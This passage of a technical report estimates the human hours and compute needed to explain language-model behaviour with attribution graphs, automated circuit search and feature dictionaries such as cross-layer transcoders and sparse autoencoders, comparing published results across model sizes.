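| Time on a success | Time on a failure | Hours per successful explanation |
|---|---|---|
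| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 2.5 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 8 |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 12 |

The range of 1.5 to 12 hours leaves out at least part of the validation. It also depends on a generous definition of success, since Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

How much an explanation covers depends partly on how many nodes the analyst reads. Suppose the 55 nodes in the acronym example take two hours, or a little over two minutes each. At that rate, the 236-node version of the same graph would take almost nine hours, and completeness would rise from 0.70 to 0.87. Analysts can keep to two hours per graph on a model of any size by pruning more of the graph. But if a larger model uses more features for the same prompt, the explanation they reach in that time will be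 less complete.

Prompt length is harder to deal with. Anthropic notes that its examples contain tens of words, while modern models write thousands when reasoning. If reading time grew in proportion to length, a text 100 times as long would take 200 hours instead of two. Pruning the graph could reduce that time, but too much pruning would hide how the parts of a long argument fit together.

A general account of a behaviour also takes more than one graph. Some of the work on one prompt carries over to similar prompts. Birardi found that about 64 per cent of the features stayed the same when one city replaced another in the same sentence, with much more overlap in early layers than in late ones. But Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. An analyst comparing those twelve graphs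 would have to recognise that different features had the same function.

Labels can be wrong too. Most behaviours can't be checked exhaustively, but for addition, researchers can run a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature fires. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

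### What the graphs leave out

Some of the failures have known causes, the most important of which is attention. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows which information moved from one position to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model found that word by searching for what had followed "Aunt" before.

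The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph connects that answer to features on the letter B, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues spent months on a similar behaviour and identified heads that direct attention to the right letter. The indirect-object circuit also depends on heads that steer attention, in its case away from the repeated name. For behaviours like these, the quicker method leaves out the step that the slower studies found.

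Covering attention would make the graphs much larger, because the strength of attention between two positions depends on pairs of features, one at each position. If each position has 235 active features, every pair of positions has about 55,000 feature pairs. Researchers have proposed an extension that accounts for attention, but as of August 2025 nobody had reproduced it on openly available models, according to the Neuronpedia overview.

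Error nodes are the second gap. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and whatever it misses ends up in nodes that have no inputs and can't be interpreted. Analysts can often work around these nodes on ordinary text. But when the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, almost every node at the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why it had refused. In the Neuronpedia overview, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important circuits in many cases. The problem is worse on strange inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers want to understand.

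A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity is what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so they do not appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such comparisons at least double the number of graphs, and the analyst has to think of a suitable second prompt.

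A readable graph may still describe the transcoder better than the model. An earlier team had traced by hand how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, studied the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder. The new features were interpretable, but they suggested a different explanation from the earlier team's. Many fired only for a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Explanations of addition also differ. Other researchers have found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show what look like entries in a lookup table. The estimate of one to two hours does not include the further experiments needed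 to decide between such explanations.

### The cases in order of size

The next table lists the main cases by parameter count, with the two models whose size Anthropic has not published at the end.

| Model | Behaviour | What researchers isolated | Labour | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 117 million | Naming the indirect object | 26 attention heads | Five authors, no hours given | MLPs; hardest completeness tests |
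| Gemma-2 2B | Various short prompts | About 34 features in six or seven supernodes per graph | Several days for a newcomer's first graph | Attention; most features unlabelled |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | Choosing the letter of an answer | 45 heads and MLPs | Seven authors, "many month" | Earlier stages; meaning of the heads |
| 18-layer research model | Completing an acronym | 55 nodes at the default setting | Not given | Attention; error nodes |
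| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ten case studies | Supernode diagrams drawn from pruned graphs | One to two hours per graph, plus validation | Attention; error nodes; inactive features |

Researchers have also traced circuits in models between Gemma and Chinchilla in size. *ADAG* (2026) works with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder, and repeats its analyses on Qwen3 32B. But it uses language models to describe the results, so it provides no data on how many hours people need.

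Only some of the hundredfold difference between the months spent on Chinchilla and the hours spent on a Haiku graph is a real gain in speed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that tracing a graph takes drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch. But the two figures also cover different work. The Chinchilla team had to set up its tools on a very large model and wanted an account that held across many questions. The hours for Haiku cover one prompt, on a model for which colleagues had already trained a transcoder and built an interface.

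The choice of cases also distorts the record. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues call their examples a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can show. The one-in-four success rate is more informative because it includes failures, but the researchers chose those prompts too, and most were short and built around a clear question. The rate could be quite different on prompts drawn at random from real use.

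These cases also can't show how hours depend on model size, because no one has timed equally skilled analysts on the same behaviour in models of different sizes. The Neuronpedia overview lists as an open problem measuring how long it takes to get from a new behaviour to a correct, validated hypothesis. It also reports that users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site by August 2025. Reading them all at two hours each would have taken over 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, so software was probably already producing graphs faster than people would study them.

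As a rule of thumb, an experienced analyst needs about eight hours, with a range of 1.5 to 12, for each successful explanation of a prompt tens of words long, not counting full validation. This assumes that the model already has a transcoder and that one attempt in four succeeds. The computation for a full graph grows with the square of the prompt length and at least in proportion to model size. If the number of nodes is capped, it grows in proportion to each.

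## Benchmarks of automated circuit search

Software can do much of the repetitive patching involved in tracing a circuit by hand. The computing it needs depends on how many connections the model has and how many runs the software uses for each. Accuracy is harder to measure, because researchers know the true circuits of only a few models.

### ACDC tests one connection at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). A person first supplies prompts that bring out the behaviour and matching prompts that don't. For the indirect-object task, the altered prompts name three different people, so there is no repeated name to rule out. The person also chooses the units of the search, usually attention heads and MLP layers, and a threshold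 τ.

ACDC treats the model as a network in which each connection carries the output of one component to a later one. It works backwards from the output:

1. Take a component and one of the connections leading into it.
2. Replace what that connection carries with its value from the altered prompt, and run the model.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions are from those of the intact model.
4. If cutting the connection has increased that distance by less than τ, remove it permanently. Otherwise restore it.
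5. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move on to earlier components.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's probabilities *p* and the cut-down model's probabilities *q*:

KL = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits other researchers had traced by hand. One was the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a war's dates with an end year later than the start year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and the earlier researchers had found all 68. On the indirect-object task, a run with 50 prompts took eight minutes on an A100 and returned nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the hand-traced circuit. That run used a simplified network, and some larger runs took several hours.

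None of the nine heads were "negative" heads, which push the model away from the right name. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found some negative heads, but it then kept 443 connections, including some to heads that the original study had not linked to the task.

The results also depend heavily on what the software measures. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the connections in the hand-traced circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 when it measured KL divergence but 0.59 when it measured the model's preference for one name over the other. The hand-traced circuit is itself an unreliable reference. The version Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 connections because they linked every head in one group to every head in the next.

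### How the number of connections grows

Each attention head has three inputs. Its query and key determine which positions it takes information from, and its value determines what it copies. Each input can receive the output of any component in an earlier layer, as well as the starting list of numbers for the token. For a model with *L* layers of *H* heads, the number of outputs available to each layer's heads, added up over all layers, is:

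*S* = *L* + (*H* + 1) × *L* × (*L* − 1) ÷ 2

The table gives the resulting number of connections in GPT-2 small and in a model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, the same layout as Chinchilla.

| Connections | Formula | GPT-2 small | 80 layers of 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into heads | 3 × *H* × *S* | 31,320 | 39,452,160 |
| Into MLPs | *S* + *L* × *H* | 1,014 | 210,600 |
| Into the final output | 1 + *L* × (*H* + 1) | 157 | 5,201 |
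| Inside heads | 3 × *L* × *H* | 432 | 15,360 |
| Total | | 32,923 | 39,683,321 |

The first total matches the one Conmy and colleagues report. Nearly all the connections run between pairs of heads, so the total is roughly 1.5 times the square of the number of heads. The larger model has 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and about 1,200 times as many connections.

Suppose a search uses 50 prompts of 20 tokens each, and the larger model has 70 billion parameters. One forward pass over all the prompts takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 0.28 seconds on an H100 at half its peak speed. Testing every connection would take about 3,100 GPU-hours, compared with 15 seconds for GPT-2 small. ACDC took eight minutes on an older GPU and with fewer connections, which shows that real software runs much slower than these ideal speeds.

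### Attribution patching and its correction

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by using gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric (the measure of the behaviour) would change if an activation changed slightly. For each connection, the software calculates:

estimated effect = (normal activation − altered activation) · gradient of the metric

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The activations come from one forward pass on the normal prompts and one on the altered prompts, and all the gradients come from a single backward pass. Barez and colleagues therefore count two forward passes and one backward pass in total, however many connections there are. A backward pass takes about twice as much computing as a forward pass, so the whole search takes about as much as four forward passes.

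The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the normal activation and the altered one. Suppose the metric rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0 = 0 and the software would discard a connection that matters.

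A correction called integrated gradients averages the gradient over *m* points between the two activations:

corrected effect = (normal − altered) · average gradient at altered + (*k* ÷ *m*) × (normal − altered), for *k* = 1 to *m*

With five steps, the example has points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.6. Fifty steps would give 0.96, close to the true effect of 1.

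Integrated gradients has two common versions. One changes the model's input gradually from the altered prompt to the normal one and reruns the whole model at each step. The other changes the activations gradually, one layer at a time, so the number of steps is multiplied by the number of layers. The next table lists the compute each method needs in forward passes, counting a backward pass as two and using five steps for integrated gradients.

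| Method | GPT-2 small | 80 layers of 64 heads | Ideal GPU time, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 32,923 | 39.7 million | 3,100 hours |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 4 | 1 second |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 17 | 17 | 5 seconds |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 182 | 1,202 | 6 minutes |

These methods rank the connections, but someone still has to decide how many to keep. A common approach is a binary search for the smallest circuit that performs well enough. Searching circuits of up to 5 per cent of all connections takes about 11 more runs for GPT-2 small and 21 for the larger model.

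### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared search methods on four kinds of task: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark tests a circuit by patching everything outside it and measuring how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to the altered prompt's answer:

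faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything patched) ÷ (full model's preference − preference with everything patched)

If the full model's preference is 4, the fully patched model's is −4 and the circuit's is 2, faithfulness is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference exactly. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and combined the distances from 1 into one score, where lower is better.

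| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

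On the indirect-object task, the fast methods did as well on the 8-billion-parameter model as on GPT-2 small. They scored much worse on the harder science questions with the same 8-billion-parameter model, so task difficulty seems to matter more than model size. The uncorrected estimate did best on those questions, although integrated gradients on inputs was the strongest method on average.

The poor result for exact patching on Qwen is surprising, since exact patching measures directly what the other methods only estimate. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the result. It also measures each connection's effect with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when many are cut together. (ACDC avoids this problem by leaving earlier cuts in place, but its results can then depend on the order of testing.)

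A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team kept only connections whose estimated effects had the same sign across repeated samples of the prompts. It scored 0.03 on the easier science questions with Gemma-2 2B, against 0.04 for the best earlier methods. But it scored 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Another team averaged the results of several methods and did better on a second measure, which rewards circuits that raise performance. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. Nobody submitted results for the harder science questions, and the organisers did not compare running times.

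### Tests on models with known circuits

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers and still differ from the one the model uses. To check directly whether a search method finds the right circuit, researchers train small transformers to implement circuits they specified in advance. InterpBench contains 86 such models.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used 16 of these models, plus an indirect-object case, to test a method called CircuitLasso. It runs the model once on each prompt, records the activations and does no patching at all. It then looks for a small set of earlier activations that predict each later one. If *X* is the table of activations and *A* the table of connection strengths, it minimises:

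(squared error in predicting *X* from earlier activations using *A*) + λ × (sum of the absolute values in *A*)

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer connections. Whatever remains is the proposed circuit.

The table gives average errors on the 16 synthetic cases. Precision is the share of proposed connections that are correct, and recall is the share of true connections that the method finds. The running times are averages over all 17 cases on one A100.

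| Method | Missed connections | False connections | Precision | Recall | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2.23 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 33.7 s |
| Integrated gradients | 1.65 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 16.3 s |

Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as integrated gradients at a third of the running time. Its total error is close, at 2.34 connections per case against 2.19 for integrated gradients. But the true circuits have only two to eight connections, with an average of 3.3, so a program that always returned an empty circuit would make 3.3 errors per case, hardly more than attribution patching's 3.08. Even integrated gradients found only half of the true connections, and in one case none of the three methods found any.

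The indirect-object case has a larger circuit. Averaged over all 17 cases, the total errors were 3.61 for attribution patching, 2.98 for integrated gradients and 3.16 for CircuitLasso. Those averages imply about 12, 16 and 16 errors on the indirect-object case, so attribution patching, the simplest method, did best there. One case is too few to rank the methods, but the correction evidently doesn't always help.

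CircuitLasso's speed may matter more for searches over features than over components. The dictionaries that Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2 small have 32,768 features per layer, which allows over a billion possible connections between two neighbouring layers, too many to test one at a time. On Gemma-2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for predicting people's professions from short biographies, against 908 seconds for a method based on interventions. However, that experiment covered features at only one layer, and the times exclude the manual work of interpreting the features.

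Because CircuitLasso skips interventions, it can report correlations as connections. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that the two kinds of word often occur in the same sentences. An analyst would need to patch the model to find out which proposed links are real.

### The largest models searched

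Most of these comparisons stop at 8 or 9 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues mention a search on CodeLlama-13B that used edge pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep by gradient descent. The ADAG study went up to Qwen3 32B. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) includes results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about the size of Chinchilla.

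Memory is more likely than the number of passes to keep most tests small, since attribution patching needs so few passes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the search must store activations as well. Arad and colleagues list memory, running time and limited access to GPUs as possible reasons for the many gaps in the shared task's results. Following a circuit through training takes even more computation, because researchers have to search many saved versions of each model.

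### Whether circuits carry over to larger models

If large models solved a task the same way small ones do, analysts could do most of the work on a small model and only check the result on a large one. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), using Pythia, a family of models that share an architecture and training data. They used integrated gradients to search for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 points in training. The four tasks were predicting indirect objects, later years, gendered pronouns and verbs that agree with their subjects. For each, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

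The indirect-object circuit was examined most closely. In every model from 160 million parameters up, some attention heads copied the right name, others suppressed the repeated name, and a third group directed the copying heads. Interventions confirmed that these steps accounted for most of the relevant effect. The circuits differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked one type of head that detects repeated names. Larger models also used more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the later-year task.

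Individual heads changed more during training than the overall method did. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over the copying. An analyst who had labelled that head would have had to find the heads that replaced it in the later version, but the explanation of the method would still have applied.

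Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the computing required. They also warn that small models can do all four tasks, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. This limits how much small models can help with safety research, which often concerns abilities they lack, such as the multiple-choice ability missing from the smaller Chinchilla model.

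Later tests partly support the idea that circuits carry over from small models to larger ones. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) introduces a method that learns to match components in a small model with those in a larger one, then uses the smaller model's circuit to predict the larger model's. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more faithful than circuits found by scoring the larger model's components directly. That baseline is fairly weak, because methods that score whole components did much worse on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark than methods that score connections.

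The study of Llama models reports an overlap between circuits in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of 0.82 for modular arithmetic, 0.74 for factual questions and 0.67 for working out what a pronoun refers to. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers first paired features whose activations were correlated, and the choice of pairs affects these figures.

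Even within one model, the circuits found for variants of the same task can differ considerably. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares the top 5 per cent of connections for variants that differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. The average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, equivalent to two circuits of equal size sharing between 46 and 80 per cent of their connections. In one of the worst cases, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit found for one variant had a faithfulness of 39 per cent on another, whose own circuit reached 93 per cent. An analyst therefore has to check that a circuit holds for other versions of the same prompts before asking whether it carries over to a larger model.

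### The work left to people

Before any of these searches can start, a person has to notice a behaviour, collect examples of it and choose a way to measure it. Most methods also need an altered version of every prompt. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that offers 13 search methods through one interface. Eleven of them need paired prompts, and Seth and colleagues say the field relies on the same few standard tasks because good pairs are hard to write. CircuitKIT can generate altered prompts from templates, but a person has to write the templates. It also runs several tests of faithfulness, because changing the values used to replace activations can reverse the ranking of search methods.

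The tasks are also short. The Pythia study and the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark both score a choice between brief answers, so neither shows how to search for the circuit behind a long piece of reasoning. The connection counts above also count a head as one component across all positions in the text. Treating each position separately would multiply the count by at least the number of tokens. Conmy and colleagues chose not to separate positions on a task with long prompts because it would have slowed their experiments too much.

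After the search, the analyst still has to explain what the components on the resulting list do, which was the harder part of the Chinchilla study. The list is probably incomplete too. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, and note that the remaining components may handle unusual cases.

As a rule of thumb, finding the components involved in a simple task takes about as much computing as 15 to 40 forward passes over the prompts, including choosing the circuit size. The number of passes barely changes with model size, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the computing. For the same increase in parameters, the computing needed to test every connection separately would grow about 215-fold, if depth and the number of heads per layer grow at the same rate. The estimate assumes that answers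 are short, that someone has already prepared the prompt pairs and metric, and that the search uses integrated gradients on inputs or plain attribution patching. It doesn't cover the hours needed to explain the components, and the search may miss half or more of the true connections.

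## Computing needed to build feature dictionaries for larger models

A search over attention heads and MLP layers needs only the model, but a search over features also needs a feature dictionary, which researchers have to train for each model. The estimate of eight hours per explained prompt was for a model that already had one. The compute needed to train a dictionary depends partly on the model's width and depth, and partly on how many features researchers choose to learn and how much text they use.

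### The cost of a cross-layer transcoder

Training a network takes about six FLOPs per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. Nearly all the weights in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are output weights. A feature in the first layer writes to all *L* layers and a feature in the last layer writes to one, so the average is (*L* + 1) ÷ 2. Each of those connections needs as many weights as the model is wide. So:

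training FLOPs ≈ 6 × tokens × features × width × (*L* + 1) ÷ 2

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute for CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The models' dimensions and the amount of training text come from Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). The figures in rows marked "calculated" were derived for this report, using the formula above and, for pretraining, six FLOPs per parameter per token.

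| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 1.6 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 1.6 |
| CLT features, all layers | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 |
| CLT training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 |
| CLT training, published estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 18 |
| CLT training, calculated | 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 19 |
| Time on H100 GPUs, published estimate | 210 hours | 3,844 hours | 18 |
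| Pretraining tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 4 |
| Pretraining, calculated | 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs | 14 |
| CLT as a share of pretraining, calculated | 1.2% | 1.6% | |

The formula comes within 2 per cent of both estimates. (It ignores the CLT's input weights, which would add 5 to 7 per cent.)

The larger model has 3.5 times as many parameters, but its CLT takes 18 times the compute. Training on three times as much text and learning 2.5 times as many features account for a factor of 7.5, and the extra width and depth account for the remaining factor of 2.5. The number of features also grows with the model's width and depth, because both dictionaries have about 33 features per layer for each unit of width.

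That regularity makes it possible to work out how the cost should grow. If the number of features per unit of width stays the same, the total number of features grows as width × depth. If the training text grows in proportion to the features, the formula then gives:

training FLOPs ∝ (width × depth)³

When width and depth grow at the same rate, the compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the model's parameter count, so a model with ten times the parameters needs 100 times the compute for its CLT. Pretraining compute also grows with the square of the parameter count if developers increase the training text in proportion to the parameters. The CLT would then need about the same fraction of pretraining compute at any model size.

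Two estimates, both using settings chosen by the same team, are weak evidence of a trend. The shares are also slightly too high, because Google trained both models partly on a larger model's predictions, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to produce those predictions.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic has used much larger dictionaries. Its biggest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's width or depth, but a CLT for Gemma 2 9B with that many features and tokens would take 32 times the compute in the table. This would be 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about 120,000 H100-hours, which is half the compute used to pretrain Gemma 2 9B.

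Spread over 1,000 explanations, the 3,844-hour CLT costs less than four GPU-hours each and the 120,000-hour one costs about 120.

### Cheaper training

Training a separate transcoder for each layer saves compute because each feature then has only one set of input weights and one set of output weights. For a model as deep as Gemma 2 9B, training these transcoders takes about an eleventh of the compute of training a CLT with the same number of features.

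Ameisen and colleagues still prefer CLTs, because a CLT needs far fewer features than per-layer transcoders to reach a given level of performance. With equal training compute, they found that CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. CLT graphs are also easier to read. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Graphs from per-layer transcoders often show the same concept passing through a chain of near-identical features.

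Skipping inactive features can also reduce compute. Only 235 of the 30 million features in the Haiku dictionary are active on an average token, but ordinary matrix multiplication processes the output weights of all of them. Software that handles only the active features could in principle cut compute by a factor of up to *L* ÷ 2, according to Ameisen and colleagues, who had not built it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used such software in *Gemma Scope 2* and report that compute for dictionaries spanning several layers then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than with its square. The number of weights still grows with the square, so they had to split each dictionary across many chips.

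Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured the gain on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. Each training step ran 2.9 times as fast. The speedup was below the theoretical maximum of 18 times partly because the software must still compute every feature's input to find out which features are active.

Zhuo and colleagues' main contribution was a way to avoid repeated training runs. The usual method penalises active features, but researchers can't predict how many features a given penalty will leave active, so they have to train several times to find a suitable value. Zhuo and colleagues instead rank all the features in all layers for each token and keep the top 360. In their comparison, the penalty method ended with 452 active features and left 32.2 per cent of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, against 27.1 per cent for the ranking method. Dead features,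 which had not fired in roughly the last 8 million training tokens, take up memory and compute without explaining anything. They made up 41 per cent of the dictionary with the penalty method and 3 per cent with the ranking method.

McDougall and colleagues also shortened training by starting each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones they had already trained. Even with these reductions in computing, they trained CLTs for only the two smallest of their five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, they trained single-layer dictionaries and dictionaries that span only four layers.

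A dictionary can sometimes serve more than one version of a model. Google's first public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for Gemma 2, included some trained on the base 9B model and others trained on its chat-tuned version. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) inserted both kinds into the chat model. The base model's SAEs harmed the chat model's predictions barely more than those trained on the chat model, although they reconstructed its activations somewhat less accurately. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues adapted the base model's SAEs to the chat versions instead of starting again. Both approaches save computing when versions share a base model, but a newly pretrained model needs a new dictionary.

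### What a full collection takes

Training a single SAE takes fairly little computing. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B, each trained on 8 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report that a batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older type of Google processor. At that speed, training one SAE takes about 24 hours.

Gemma Scope took a lot of compute because it includes many SAEs. It covers three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), as well as a few layers of the 27B model. That makes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting the versions with different numbers of active features. Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20 per cent of that used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind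 (2024) puts it at about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. By the calculation in the table, that 15 per cent is 6.7 × 10²² FLOPs, about ten times the estimate for a CLT on the same model.

Much of that computing went into training dictionaries with different sizes and settings so that outside researchers could choose among them. A laboratory that knew which dictionary it wanted could train far fewer.

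### Collecting and storing activations

A dictionary learns from activations, so researchers must first run the model over the training text. For Gemma 2 9B and 3 billion tokens, this takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than 1 per cent of the compute for training the CLT. The difficulty is the volume of data:

storage = tokens × width × bytes per number × places in the model

Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B takes 115 terabytes, at four bytes per number. All the places in the 2B and 9B models together took about 19 petabytes, and Gemma Scope as a whole stored about 22 petabytes. Google DeepMind kept the data because it wanted to train many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days costs at most about a tenth as much as regenerating them by running the model again.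 Reading the data fast enough was also a problem, since training a single SAE requires more than a gigabyte per second to keep its chips busy. The team built servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to several training runs.

The second collection was about five times as large. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing approximately 110 petabytes.

The largest model with a published account of this process is Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire recorded the model's activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

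Speed was the main obstacle. Goodfire gives the example of a naive set-up that processes 100 tokens per second, which would take almost a year to finish the job. Its engineers modified SGLang, a program that companies use to serve models to customers at high speed. They gave the model existing text, which it can process many tokens at a time, whereas it has to generate new text one token at a time. The software copied activations to a spare area of GPU memory and moved them to disk in the background, so the model could keep running. It also tracked which activations belonged to which text, because SGLang merges short texts and splits long ones to keep the GPUs busy.

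A machine with eight GPUs reached 14,000 tokens per second. With ten such machines, the job takes six hours, or roughly 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning, but doesn't report the compute for that step or how much of the data the SAE left unexplained.

Collecting activations is therefore practical even for a trillion-parameter model. But Goodfire recorded only one layer, and a CLT needs them all. Ameisen and colleagues point out that recording every layer takes no more FLOPs than recording one, since the model computes them all anyway, but it multiplies the amount of data to move by the number of layers. At 33 terabytes per layer for 3 billion tokens, a 60-layer model would produce about 2 petabytes. With the 16 billion tokens Anthropic used on Haiku, it would produce over 10 petabytes, about half of what Gemma Scope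 stored for hundreds of SAEs.

### What larger dictionaries still miss

No dictionary yet reconstructs a language model's activations exactly. Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer research model had 10 million features, was trained on about 3 billion tokens, and had an average reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. The Haiku CLT had three times as many features and five times as much training text, but its error was 21.7 per cent. The two models also differ in training, since the smaller one was only pretrained while Haiku was tuned further. Still, tripling the dictionary was not enough to keep the error constant in a more capable model.

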